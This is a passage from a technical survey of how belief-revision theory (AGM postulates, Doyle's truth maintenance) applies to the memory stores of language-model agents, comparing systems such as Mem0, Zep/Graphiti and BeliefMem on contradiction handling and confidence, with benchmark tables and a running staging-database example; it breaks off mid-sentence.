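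Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that "there is a book" at 3 p.m. doesn't compete with what was on the table at 2 p.m. Friedman and Halpern take this further in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. They argue that revision requires the truth of each proposition to stay fixed, but that the world itself can change. Adding a date turns "Staging uses db-2", which can become false, into "Staging used db-2 on 3 March", which can't. They show that if every proposition in an update problem carries a time, the problem comes very close to meeting AGM's requirements for revision.

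A store of dated sentences therefore avoids many apparent contradictions, though the agent still has to infer what is true today from an observation made in March. Friedman and Halpern show that update, as Katsuno and Mendelzon define it, makes a strong assumption here. It always explains an observation by recent changes, with anything abnormal happening as late as possible. Given the db-5 reading, the agent would conclude that staging moved just before 2 June. If staging had really moved on 4 March, the agent would wrongly conclude that the April data was safe. The file's edit history could show when staging moved, if the agent checked it.

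Corrections and supersessions can also interact. In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2011) discuss an agent that dips what it believes is litmus paper into a beaker. If the paper turns red, the agent learns that the beaker contains an acid and that it contained one before the test. If the paper stays white, the agent should conclude that it was never litmus paper. They conclude that updating for the action and then revising for the observation is not enough in general. Their method translates each observation into a condition on the agent's initial beliefs.

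A software agent can be in the same position. If it loads data into db-2 and the data doesn't appear in staging, it may need to correct E1, an entry from months before, rather than its latest note about the upload. Hunter and Delgrande's formal results assume that actions never fail and have fully known effects. An upload can fail, so the agent would also have to check whether the upload succeeded before concluding that E1 is wrong.

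### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Unlike AGM, Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, records why an agent believes a sentence. It stores each belief with one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. A justification can also require the absence of a belief, as in "staging uses db-2, unless a later reading of the file names another database". A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise.

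Running the system on E1 and E4 requires writing down a premise that the agent used but did not record, namely that the export uses the same database as staging.

| Belief | Justification | Before 2 June | After the new reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: On 3 March the file named db-2 | Observation | In | In |
| F2: On 2 June the file named db-5 | Observation | – | In |
| R: The export uses staging's database | Assumption | In | In |
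| E1: Staging uses db-2 | F1, unless a later reading differs | In | Out |
| E4: The nightly export reads from db-2 | E1 and R | In | Out |

When F2 arrives, the justification for E1 fails and E1 goes out. E4 depended on E1, so it goes out too, even though its text never mentions staging. The agent now has no reason to believe either one, but the system doesn't treat them as false. The agent should check the export before relying on E4.

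If a user had also told the agent that the export reads from db-2, E4 would have a second justification and would stay in. If the agent withdraws F2 as a misreading, E1 and E4 both come back in without being inferred again. This resembles Recovery but avoids the Cleopatra problem, because a belief returns only when its recorded reasons hold again. The system also has to reject circular support. Otherwise an agent that later cited E4 as evidence for E1 could keep both in after losing the file reading.

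Johan de Kleer's later design (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agent memory, notes that this lets several contexts coexist. An agent that doesn't yet know whether staging has moved could work out the consequences of both possibilities without committing to either.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) takes from Doyle the idea of keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, and adds a list of repairs that previously failed. Its rule for what to re-examine at step $t$ is

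$$S_t = \mathrm{Desc}^*(C_t \cup D_{t-1}) \cap V_{\mathrm{artifact}}.$$

$C_t$ contains the sources that have changed, $D_{t-1}$ contains the maintenance checks that failed earlier, and $\mathrm{Desc}^*$ finds everything that depends on either. The intersection limits the result to the claims, plans and other artifacts that the agent maintains. If the agent fixes E1 in June but its check of E4 fails, E4 remains on the list in July even if no file has changed since.

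### When the sentences are in ordinary language

Doyle's system can follow a dependency only if somebody has recorded it. In a store of ordinary sentences, a language model usually does the recording. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes Tether, a system in which a model extracts the justifications from dialogue but is given only part of the store. If that part doesn't include E1, E4 may never be linked to it.

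The model also has to decide whether new information affects an entry. *TRACE* (2026), which governs memory in groups of agents, gives the example of a travel itinerary that a later discussion about trains doesn't invalidate. A confirmed change of destination, however, can invalidate a recommendation that depended on the old destination. TRACE first scans broadly for possible conflicts, then has a verifier compare each pair with the original observations. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so the design can't guarantee that it finds every dependency. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that a wrong judgment can leave an outdated entry in place or trigger an unnecessary revision.

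Asking a second model to check the evidence may not help. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) observes that a judge model is usually asked whether some evidence supports a claim, whereas maintenance depends on whether the system would still have produced the claim from the remaining evidence. A judge might still find E4 plausible after E1 has gone, because exports often read from a database called db-2. Doyle's system and its successors solved the problem of passing on a retraction when the justifications are correct, but *Keep Your Receipts* concludes that a language model doesn't reliably supply correct justifications. Even with correct justifications, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard.

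Wording also causes trouble, because extensionality requires an agent to treat equivalent sentences alike, but a program that compares text won't match "Staging runs on db-2" to E1. How an agent divides information into entries matters too. *Dynamics of Beliefs* points out that methods sensitive to syntax have to distinguish a base from the single sentence that joins its members with "and". If a single entry reads "Staging uses db-2 and Dana must approve deployments", an agent that removes the whole entry loses the approval rule along with the database name. Storing the two facts as separate entries would let it remove only the database name.

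The success postulate is perhaps the least suitable one for an agent that reads web pages and log files because, taken literally, it would make the agent accept any sentence it receives. Many stores come close to this with last-write-wins, the rule that the newest entry on a subject replaces the older ones. Under this rule, a user's vague recollection in June would replace what the agent read in a file in May, even though the file is stronger evidence.

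Logicians have developed several kinds of non-prioritized revision, in which the agent doesn't have to accept new input and may reject some or all of it. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones. Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. If E2, the rule that Dana must approve deployments, were a core belief, the agent would reject a web page's claim that deployments no longer need approval. It would also reject that claim from Dana, unless the developers had given her a way to change the core beliefs. Selective revision accepts part of an input, for instance the new database name but not the claim about approvals in the same message. Each method needs some measure of how credible the new sentence and the old ones are. Working systems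 try to provide one through their methods for settling conflicts and, in some of them, confidence scores.

### Proofs for a memory graph

In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) tries to apply AGM to a working store. The system, Kumiho, keeps each memory as an item with a series of versions that cannot be changed. A movable tag marks the current version, and the tagged versions together form the belief base. To revise a belief, the agent writes a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. To contract, it removes the tag or marks the item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches. The old text remains in the graph, so a user can still look up what the agent believed on an earlier date.

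Park presents proofs that these operations satisfy Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, together with Relevance and Core-Retainment. Superexpansion and Subexpansion remain open, because proving them would require a suitable entrenchment ordering. That ordering could be based on recency, the number of beliefs that depend on an entry, or confidence scores, and Park suggests that preferences, facts and inferences may each need a different one.

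Park rejects Recovery. Suppose one version contains the beliefs $A$, $B$ and $C$. Contracting by $A$ removes the tag from the whole version, so $B$ and $C$ are lost too. Adding $A$ again creates a new version that contains only $A$. Park argues that this is correct for a system with a history, since anyone who wants the old state back can deliberately return the tag to the earlier version.

But the same example breaks Relevance and Core-Retainment. Park's logic treats every stored belief as independent of the others, so $B$ never helps to imply $A$, and neither postulate allows the system to remove $B$. The proofs state that adding $B$ back does not restore $A$, and rely instead on the two having been stored together, which does not satisfy the postulates. The proofs work if each item holds a single belief, which Kumiho supports, but then removing $A$ and adding it back restores the whole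 base, so Recovery holds after all.

The proof of Vacuity has a similar problem. In this logic, "the database for staging is db-2" and "the database for staging is db-5" are distinct atoms, so they can't contradict each other. Under Vacuity, learning about db-5 should therefore remove nothing. Yet in Park's worked example, a user's new preference for cool colours replaces an old preference for warm ones. The logic would need a rule that an item has only one current value. Park acknowledges that the logic can't express such rules, and expects that strengthening it would bring back known impossibility results for more expressive logics.

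Consistency is easy to satisfy for the same reason. A store with both database names counts as consistent. In practice, the agent avoids keeping both names current by filing the new one under the same item as the old one. If it calls the first item "staging-database" and the second "staging-db", both names stay current. Park states that choosing the item and turning sentences into atoms happen before the formal part begins and depend on the agent's instructions.

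The graph also doesn't resolve the earlier example with three answers, because it contracts only beliefs that a version states explicitly. No entry says that the export reads from db-2, so contracting by that claim removes neither $r$ nor $s$, even though together they imply it. Kumiho can follow recorded dependency links from a changed belief to others that may need review, but it only lists them for the agent and doesn't change the base.

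Park reports that Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in a test of the claimed postulates. Park also reports that it correctly refused 97.5% of 446 adversarial questions on LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, and attributes this to its graph containing no fabricated information. The postulates don't guarantee that the graph is free of such information. If the agent misreads db-2 as db-5, the Success postulate requires db-5 to be added to the base.

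## How stores find and settle contradictions

Belief revision theory starts with sentences already known to conflict, but an agent has to find the conflict itself. Suppose its store contains the entry "Staging uses database db-2" and a configuration file names db-5. The agent must first find that entry, and many systems fail at this step. The next step is adjudication, in which the agent decides whether to keep the entry, retire it, replace it or mark it unknown.

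### From new input to a changed store

Stores that settle contradictions at write time usually follow the same steps. A model extracts candidate entries from the session, and the software searches for old entries on the same subject. A model or a program then compares each candidate with each old entry found and decides what to do, and the software writes the result.

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe a typical extraction step in *Mem0*. When a new pair of messages arrives, a model receives it with the ten previous messages and a summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth saving. The later steps can begin if the list includes "Staging uses db-5", but the model may leave it out because the agent found the name in a file and the user never mentioned it. According to Mem0's *Platform*, a guide to a later version of the software, the old version often saved only the user's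 statements and ignored the agent's.

The search for old entries can miss E1 if the new statement words things differently. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured how much this matters, using 892 facts from Wikidata whose values changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team an athlete plays for. The statements arrived in date order, and each store had to recognize a new version of an old fact so that it could overwrite it. Murshed then asked for the current value and checked whether the first search result contained it. In one condition every statement gave the person's or organization's full name. In the other, only the first did, and later ones used a short form such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The results for the 468 test facts were:

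| How the store matches new statements to old ones | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings more similar than a cutoff | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name from a list | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Closest name on the list, by shared three-letter sequences | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names and their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect matching, accuracy drops, because short forms also make the right entry harder to find when a question arrives. Most memory systems link names only when they write an entry. When Murshed applied the three-letter method to the question as well, accuracy with short forms rose from 71.4% to 83.1%. This change takes little extra work, but the questions always used full names, and nicknames or pronouns would be harder to link. In the staging example, the software might never link the note "the rehearsal box now points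 at db-5" to E1.

Once the software has a pair of entries, it has to determine how they relate. *FadeMem* (2026) has a model choose among four labels: compatible, contradictory, the first entry subsumes the second, or the second subsumes the first. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model getting this wrong. A user named Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another dog, Scout. The model treats the second adoption as contradicting the first, deletes Buddy and saves Scout, so the store now records only one dog for Andrew.

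The right way to handle two contradictory entries can depend on why they disagree. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for memory conflicts, distinguishes dynamic conflicts, in which the facts have changed, from static ones, in which two claims can't both be true. It also includes conditional conflicts, in which each value is right under its own condition. For example, if staging has one database in Europe and another in America, an agent that deletes either entry loses correct information.

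An edit can go wrong even when the decision behind it was correct. Murshed ran an older release of Mem0 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model choosing the edits. The first search result was current for 91.3% of questions when judged by the entries' labels, but for only 57.3% when judged by their text, because the software had sometimes attached the new statement's label to an entry without changing the old wording. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a method that fetches the five stored facts nearest to a new statement and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The same Qwen model deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and 13.3% of the facts no longer appeared in the search results in any version. A stronger model, GLM-4.6, avoided most of this damage, and the search returned the current value first for 95.3% of questions.

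### What happens to db-5 under each rule

Suppose every step up to the decision has worked, so the software has E1 and "Staging uses db-5" side by side on 2 June. What happens next depends on the store's rule:

| Rule | Store afterwards | What it destroys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append everything | Both names | Nothing | The store grows, and every later read has to choose |
| Last-write-wins | db-5 | The old name and its dates | Very little computation |
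| A model picks an operation | db-5, if it picks well | Anything it deletes or rewrites | A model call for each new fact |
| Close the old entry's validity period | db-5, and db-2 with an end date | Nothing | A model call, and a search that respects the dates |
| Score the surprise | Depends on the score | Nothing immediately, but old entries fade | Several model calls and two thresholds |
| Hand-written rules | db-5, and db-2 marked inactive | Nothing | Developers have to describe each relation |
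| Trained operations | Whatever training rewarded | Possibly the old name | Training on questions with known answers |

Mem0 used to settle contradictions when it saved new facts, but now it keeps old entries and adds new ones alongside them. Its earlier version made one model call to extract facts and another to compare them with old entries. The current version makes a single call and only adds entries, which Mem0 says lets the model concentrate on understanding the input. The company reports that accuracy rose from 71.4% to 91.6% on the LoCoMo benchmark and from 67.8% to 93.4% on LongMemEval, while extraction took half as long. The new version also added keyword and entity matching to its search, so these gains don't show that it helped to stop updating old entries.

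Murshed's results for the two kinds of release are mixed. With 150 facts and full names, a model answering from the older store was right 72.0% of the time, against 62.7% for the newer one. With short forms, the newer store did better, at 58.0% against 50.0%. A plausible explanation is that comparing new facts with old ones helps when the software finds the right pair and hurts when it doesn't.

Last-write-wins would replace E1 and leave no sign that staging had used db-2, so a later agent couldn't work out where the April test data went. It would also replace the new database name with the old one if a background job processed an old chat log on 3 June. A resolver can reduce such errors by comparing evidence before it overwrites an entry. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a resolver that uses no language model. Compared with last-write-wins,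 the resolver cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on a question-answering benchmark and by 45.3% on a synthetic test of shared memory, but left more cases undecided. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares evidence scores and dates, calls a model only to break ties, and keeps the losing entry, marked "contested" or "superseded".

**A model chooses.** In the 2025 version of Mem0, GPT-4o-mini receives each new fact with the ten most similar entries and chooses one of four operations. ADD saves a new entry, UPDATE adds complementary information to an old one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. For staging, the model should delete E1 and save the db-5 entry. But E4, "The nightly export reads from db-2", would probably also be among the ten, and deleting or rewriting it would be a mistake because the model has no evidence about the export. A variant of Mem0 that stores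 a graph marks a contradicted relation as invalid instead of deleting it, so a developer could reverse the mistake.

When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep, whose underlying graph software is called Graphiti, keeps the old fact and gives it an end date. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), Zep attaches four timestamps to each fact. Two record when the fact became true and when it stopped being true, and the other two record when the system saved and retired it. In an example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a user has moved house, and Zep can still answer where the user lived in February.

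MemoryPlugin's *Updates and Conflicts*, a guide by a company that sells memory software, describes how Graphiti sets these dates. A model decides only whether two facts contradict each other, and ordinary code then sets the dates. If the old fact is still open and started before the new one, the code ends it on the date the new one starts. E1 would run from 3 March to 2 June. A fact from an old January chat log would not end E1, because it starts before E1 does.

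This procedure treats every contradiction as a supersession. If the agent had misread the file in March, E1 would need a correction, but closing its period on 2 June would leave a record that staging used db-2 all spring. The software could use the four timestamps to record the correction by retiring E1 without giving it any period of validity, but the code that MemoryPlugin describes doesn't do that.

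An end date also has no effect if the search ignores it. In Murshed's test, Graphiti marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search returned valid and invalid facts alike. The first result was current for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed put valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3%, and the answering model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

**Score the surprise.** Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, want to prevent a single odd remark from overturning a well-supported belief. Their system gives each new message a score,

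$$S = \rho\,\bigl[\lambda\, d_{\text{sem}} + (1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{conf}}\bigr],$$

where $d_{\text{sem}}$ measures how far the message is in meaning from the entries the search returned, and $d_{\text{conf}}$ how strongly it contradicts them. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The factor $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when one entry dominates the search results. Up to a score of 0.2, the system strengthens the entries that the message supports. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it saves the message's content as a tentative hypothesis, which can become a fact if more support arrives. Above 0.6, it saves a new fact and lowers the confidence of the entries that the message contradicts.

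The factor $\rho$ can keep the system from detecting a plain contradiction. Suppose the search gives E1 a score of 0.8, E4 a score of 0.6, and the other two entries 0.2 each. The published formula computes $\rho$ from the entropy of these scores, which gives about 0.12. Even a complete contradiction then gets a score of at most 0.12, and the system treats the db-5 message as consistent with the store. If E1 had scored 0.9 and the others 0.01 each, $\rho$ would be about 0.87, and the same message could trigger a correction. Having two entries about db-2 therefore makes the system less likely to detect that db-2 is out of date.

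PreCoMem sorts input into consistent, ambiguous and contradictory. It handles contradictory input with an operation called CORRECT, which treats corrections and supersessions alike. With GPT-4.1, PreCoMem scored 85.1% on LoCoMo, one point above the next best system that Zhong and colleagues tested. LoCoMo doesn't specifically test contradictions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system handles them.

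In *NeuSymMS*, a model extracts triples and a fixed set of hand-written rules settles conflicts between them. For relations that can have only one value, such as where someone lives, the rules keep the latest value. For relations that can have many, such as the languages someone speaks, they keep each value until a negation retracts it. If a developer had put pet ownership in the second group, the rules would keep both of a user's two dogs. Retracted triples stay in the database, marked inactive.

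The rules also need a test for whether two spellings mean the same thing. NeuSymMS treats values as the same if their similarity, based on the number of single-character edits between them, is at least 0.85. "db-2" and "db-5" differ in one character out of four, giving a similarity of 0.75, so the rule would recognize a conflict. But "staging-db-2" and "staging-db-5" differ in one out of twelve, giving 0.92, so the system would treat them as the same database and miss the conflict.

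BeliefBank, published by Nora Kassner and colleagues in 2021, stored a language model's own answers to yes-or-no questions about the world and used a solver to flip answers that clashed with explicit constraints. It also gave stored answers back to the model as context for new questions. Agent stores today mostly hold facts from sessions instead, and a language model that compares retrieved entries has largely replaced the solver.

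Memory-R1 has the same four operations as the older Mem0 but trains the model that chooses them. After each choice, a second model answers a question from the resulting store, and the first model gets a reward if the answer exactly matches the right one. The individual edits don't need labels, and 152 questions were enough for training. With both systems running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a judge model accepted 62.7% of Memory-R1's answers on LoCoMo and 45.7% of Mem0's. A version of Memory-R1 trained to imitate GPT-5 reached 58.8%, so most of the advantage over Mem0 did not depend on reinforcement learning.

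How a trained model handles E1 depends on the questions it saw in training. Deleting db-2 would lower its reward if some of those questions were about where old data went, but not if they were all about current values.

Longer histories make the reward harder to interpret. Suppose one training run deletes entry E1 in the third session and another keeps it. A good edit in the first run's tenth session may still lead to a wrong answer because of the earlier deletion. In Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues therefore rerun single sessions several times from the same saved store, so that differences in reward come from that session's edits. They train on histories of up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. They also penalize stores that grow beyond a set share of the conversation's length, which favours deleting old entries.

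### Scores on openly stated contradictions

The standard test of these skills is FactConsolidation, a dataset in MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They call the skill "selective forgetting". Each history is a long list of numbered statements, some of which contradict earlier ones. For instance, a list may first name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later name Thomas Kyd. According to the instructions, higher numbers are newer, so the right answer is Kyd. Questions require either one fact or a chain of facts. The longest histories have 262,000 tokens.

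Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, compare their own method with the published scores at that length:

| System | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 7% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 18% | At most 7% |
| BM25 keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| HippoRAG-v2, a graph-based store | 54% | 5% |
| GPT-4o with the history in its context | 60% | 5% |
| Reddy and Challaram, GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 27% |
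| Reddy and Challaram, GPT-4o | 93% | 41% |

Reddy and Challaram's method first fetches ten statements by keyword search. A model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number, and a line of code returns the one with the highest number. For a chained question such as "Who maintains the database that staging uses?", the method settles the first link before it asks about the second, so an old value can't misdirect the rest of the search. The comparison with general-purpose systems favours the method because it was designed for this task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the scores don't indicate how newer models would do.

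The paper's earlier title was *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the revised version finds that code accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Across four history lengths, GPT-4o-mini was right 67.2% of the time when it answered directly from the ten statements, 76.0% when it first listed the candidates and then picked the newest itself, and 78.0% when code made the final choice. On the longest histories, code made no difference. Most of the gain came with the separate listing step, although that comparison also changed the prompt and the sampling temperature. Code still has the advantage that a developer can inspect and test it.

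Picking the newest statement also helps less on more varied questions. On 45 LongMemEval questions about information that had changed, this method got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Code that picks the newest value can fail if it ignores exact repetitions. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a resolver with this flaw. Suppose three successive statements place staging on db-2, then db-5, then db-2 again. The resolver drops the third because it repeats the first word for word, and so concludes that staging uses db-5. MemoryPlugin reports that Mem0's current version also skips a new entry if its text exactly matches an old one, which could cause the same error.

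The study also found that identifying the current entry more often doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Its resolver raised the share of correctly identified entries from 47.4% to 81.2%, but GPT-4o-mini's behaviour was no more accurate, at 60.0%. With perfect labels, accuracy rose to 77.4%, so the remaining identification errors had a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

### Catching a contradiction before saving it

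*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a store can catch false information as it arrives. Its system, MOSAIC, keeps entries in a graph and compares each new one with its nearest neighbours. If a model finds a contradiction, the system updates the old entry when the new evidence is more authoritative, rejects the new entry when the old evidence is stronger, or flags both for a person to review. For staging, the current configuration file should outrank E1.

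The researchers planted 50 factual conflicts in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure. One might give a treatment target of below 160/100 where the guideline has below 130/80. MOSAIC detected 66% of the conflicts, and the best competing system detected 14%. Checking at save time clearly helped, but about a third of the errors still got through, even though both sides of each conflict were explicit. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, which matter for a system that can reject true information.

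### Deciding at write time or at read time

A store can settle a contradiction once, when it writes the new entry, or keep both entries and let the agent choose between them each time it reads them. The best argument for settling it at write time is that old entries mislead models even when the new entry is also in context.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with 74 FactConsolidation questions. In one condition, a model saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Including the outdated statement lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 100% to 87.8% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The models gave the outdated value in every new error. But in this dataset the outdated value is often the one that is true in the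 real world, such as Beaumarchais, so the models may have chosen it because they had learned it in training, not because it was old.

Murshed's facts are real, and the effect appears there too. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered from the top five search results:

| Store | First result is current | Answers correct, no dates | Answers correct, dates shown |
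|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keeps everything, moves newer of top two to front | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Keeps everything, links names in the question | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Overwrites, links names in the question | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two stores returned the same first result for all 468 questions and differed only in the later results, which included outdated versions in the store that keeps everything. Without dates, including them lowered the Qwen model's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. Sorting by date made the Qwen model's answers worse than plain similarity search did, but the same sorting improved them in a test that reversed the order of the results. So without dates, the model's choice between two versions depended partly on their order.

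Showing the year of each statement removed almost all of the difference between the store that keeps everything and the one that overwrites. The store that keeps everything did as well as the other with the Qwen model and was 1.5 points behind with GLM-4.6. This is the best evidence for settling contradictions at read time. The agent keeps the history, a wrong match at write time destroys nothing, and including the dates adds very little to the prompt.

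Keeping every version requires reliable dates, and many facts in a store don't have them. A configuration file may not record when its contents took effect, and Mem0 doesn't return the period in which a fact was valid. A store with limited space also can't keep every version. In these cases overwriting is easier to justify, provided that the store correctly matches updates to the facts they replace and the updates arrive in the right order.

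Some conflicts can't be settled by date or authority. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and a later check showed which was right. Its system recorded both reports as contested, flagged the conflict every time someone asked before the check, and then saved the result. After the check, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly. A plain store of all the reports detected 96.4% of the conflicts but answered only 57.1% of the later questions correctly. Graphiti usually accepted one report as soon as the second arrived, and answered 39.3% correctly after the check. A last-write-wins store would also have accepted one report immediately, with an even chance of being right.

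A store can settle a contradiction early without deleting the losing fact. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists designs that differ in when they settle contradictions and what they keep. APEX-MEM only appends entries and settles changes when a question arrives. TOKI resolves contradictions but keeps the losing facts in an audit record. CUPMem revises entries at write time and targets implicit conflicts, in which a new observation makes an old entry false without explicitly contradicting it.

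For staging, the safest of these options is to mark E1 as superseded on 2 June, keep it with its dates, and exclude it from ordinary searches. An agent asked to load test data would then see only db-5, but one asked to trace the April data could still find db-2. If the only evidence for db-5 were an undated remark, the store should mark both names as contested, and the agent should check the configuration file before loading anything.

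## Confidence: how strongly an entry should be held

Marking two database names "contested" records that the evidence conflicts, but not which name is more likely to be correct. Most entries include even less information about confidence. For example, E3, "Tests fail on Fridays because of the backup job", is only a guess, but nothing in the entry shows this.

A firm entry can also keep the agent from finding out that it is wrong. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls API X, gets several timeouts, saves "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on. If the timeouts came only from a rate limit, the agent never finds out, because it no longer makes the calls that would succeed. The paper calls this self-reinforcing error. Replacing the entry with "API X works" after one good call doesn't help much, since the next timeout would change it back. E3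 could have the same effect. If the agent stops running tests on Fridays, it will never see them pass on a Friday.

To avoid this, a store can attach a probability to the entry or keep several candidate explanations. For the Friday failures, these might be the backup job, a weekly surge in traffic, and a test that mishandles dates.

### Bayes' rule applied to E3

Bayes' rule gives the right change in probability when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, its odds form is

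$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Odds of $o$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

Suppose the agent gives E3 a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. It then finds a log line that is twice as likely to appear if E3 is true as if it is false, which doubles the odds. Two more independent confirmations of the same strength bring the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. But if those two confirmations are the same log line repeated in a colleague's summary and in the agent's own notes, the agent has only one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.

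The likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative explanations. Another Friday test failure doesn't favour the backup job over the traffic surge if both would cause a failure every week. Turning the backup off for one Friday would help distinguish the two explanations. If the tests still fail, and that result is ten times as likely when E3 is false, odds of 8 to 1 in favour of E3 fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 0.44.

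### BeliefMem

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, keeps several conclusions about the same question, each with its own score. It updates the store in these steps:

1. A language model extracts short conclusions from a session. It gives each one a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the session supports it.
2. The software groups conclusions by attribute, such as "cause of the Friday test failures".
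3. A new conclusion enters the store with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. If the model's number lies outside that range, the software moves it to the nearer limit.
4. Further support of strength $\Delta$ raises a score $p$ by a rule called noisy-OR, $p_{\text{new}}=\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\,0.99\bigr)$.
5. Evidence for a rival conclusion about the same attribute lowers the score to 0.25. The software keeps the earlier version as history.

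When the agent needs information, BeliefMem ranks entries by their similarity to the current input, multiplied by $\lambda^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time since the entry's last update and $\lambda$ is a decay rate. The system returns up to four candidates per attribute with their scores. An old entry therefore drops in the ranking, but its score stays the same.

If the model gives the log line about the backup a strength of 0.5, E3 enters at 0.7. Two more readings of that strength raise it to 0.85 and then 0.925, even if the agent is only rereading the same line. If the agent then finds a sign that traffic is to blame, E3 drops to 0.25 and the traffic explanation enters at 0.7 or more. One observation can therefore reverse the ranking no matter how much evidence E3 had. The result is much the same as under last-write-wins, except that the agent can still see E3. PreCoMem, the system by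 Zhong and colleagues that scores surprise, starts ambiguous observations at low confidence, which suits a guess better.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo using F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. BeliefMem averaged 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 scored 35.2 in their run, but its published score is 41.0, so BeliefMem's lead may be small.

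BeliefMem was also tested on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere. With a store built from 1,500 example games, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best system, ReadAgent, and 22.4% without memory. With 2,000 games, BeliefMem completed only 53.3%, so its lead over ReadAgent isn't secure.

Removing parts of the system gave these results:

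| Version of BeliefMem | LoCoMo F1 | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Keeps the candidates but hides their scores | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Keeps only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |

On ALFWorld, most of the difference comes from keeping the alternatives rather than from the numbers attached to them. But the comparison probably exaggerates what an ordinary store loses by keeping one conclusion, because the version that did so performed much worse than Mem0, which also stores single conclusions and completed 39.8% of the tasks.

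The main ALFWorld test also can't show whether BeliefMem prevents self-reinforcing error, because the researchers built the store from expert games before the agent started playing. In a separate test, they planted 102 wrong conclusions and then supplied a mix of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the planted one almost twice as often as a store with single conclusions did. But an agent that avoids API X would have to decide to collect such observations itself.

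### Useful entries and true entries

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, estimate the probability that an entry will help with the current task, which differs from the probability that it is true. Their system, BEAM, stores lessons from earlier problems. A lesson that recommends depth-first recursion, for example, may help with a small programming problem but fail on a large one.

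BEAM represents its estimate as a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. If the estimate starts at $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which represents no evidence, one success in one attempt gives $\text{Beta}(2,1)$, with a mean of 0.67 and a wide spread, while 97 successes in 100 attempts give $\text{Beta}(98,4)$, with a mean of 0.96 and a narrow spread. The longer record therefore has the higher mean, whereas a plain success rate would rank the single attempt higher, at 100% against 97%.

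In practice BEAM doesn't count. A 7-billion-parameter model reads the task and the entry and estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the same entry can get different values for different tasks. The system then works as follows:

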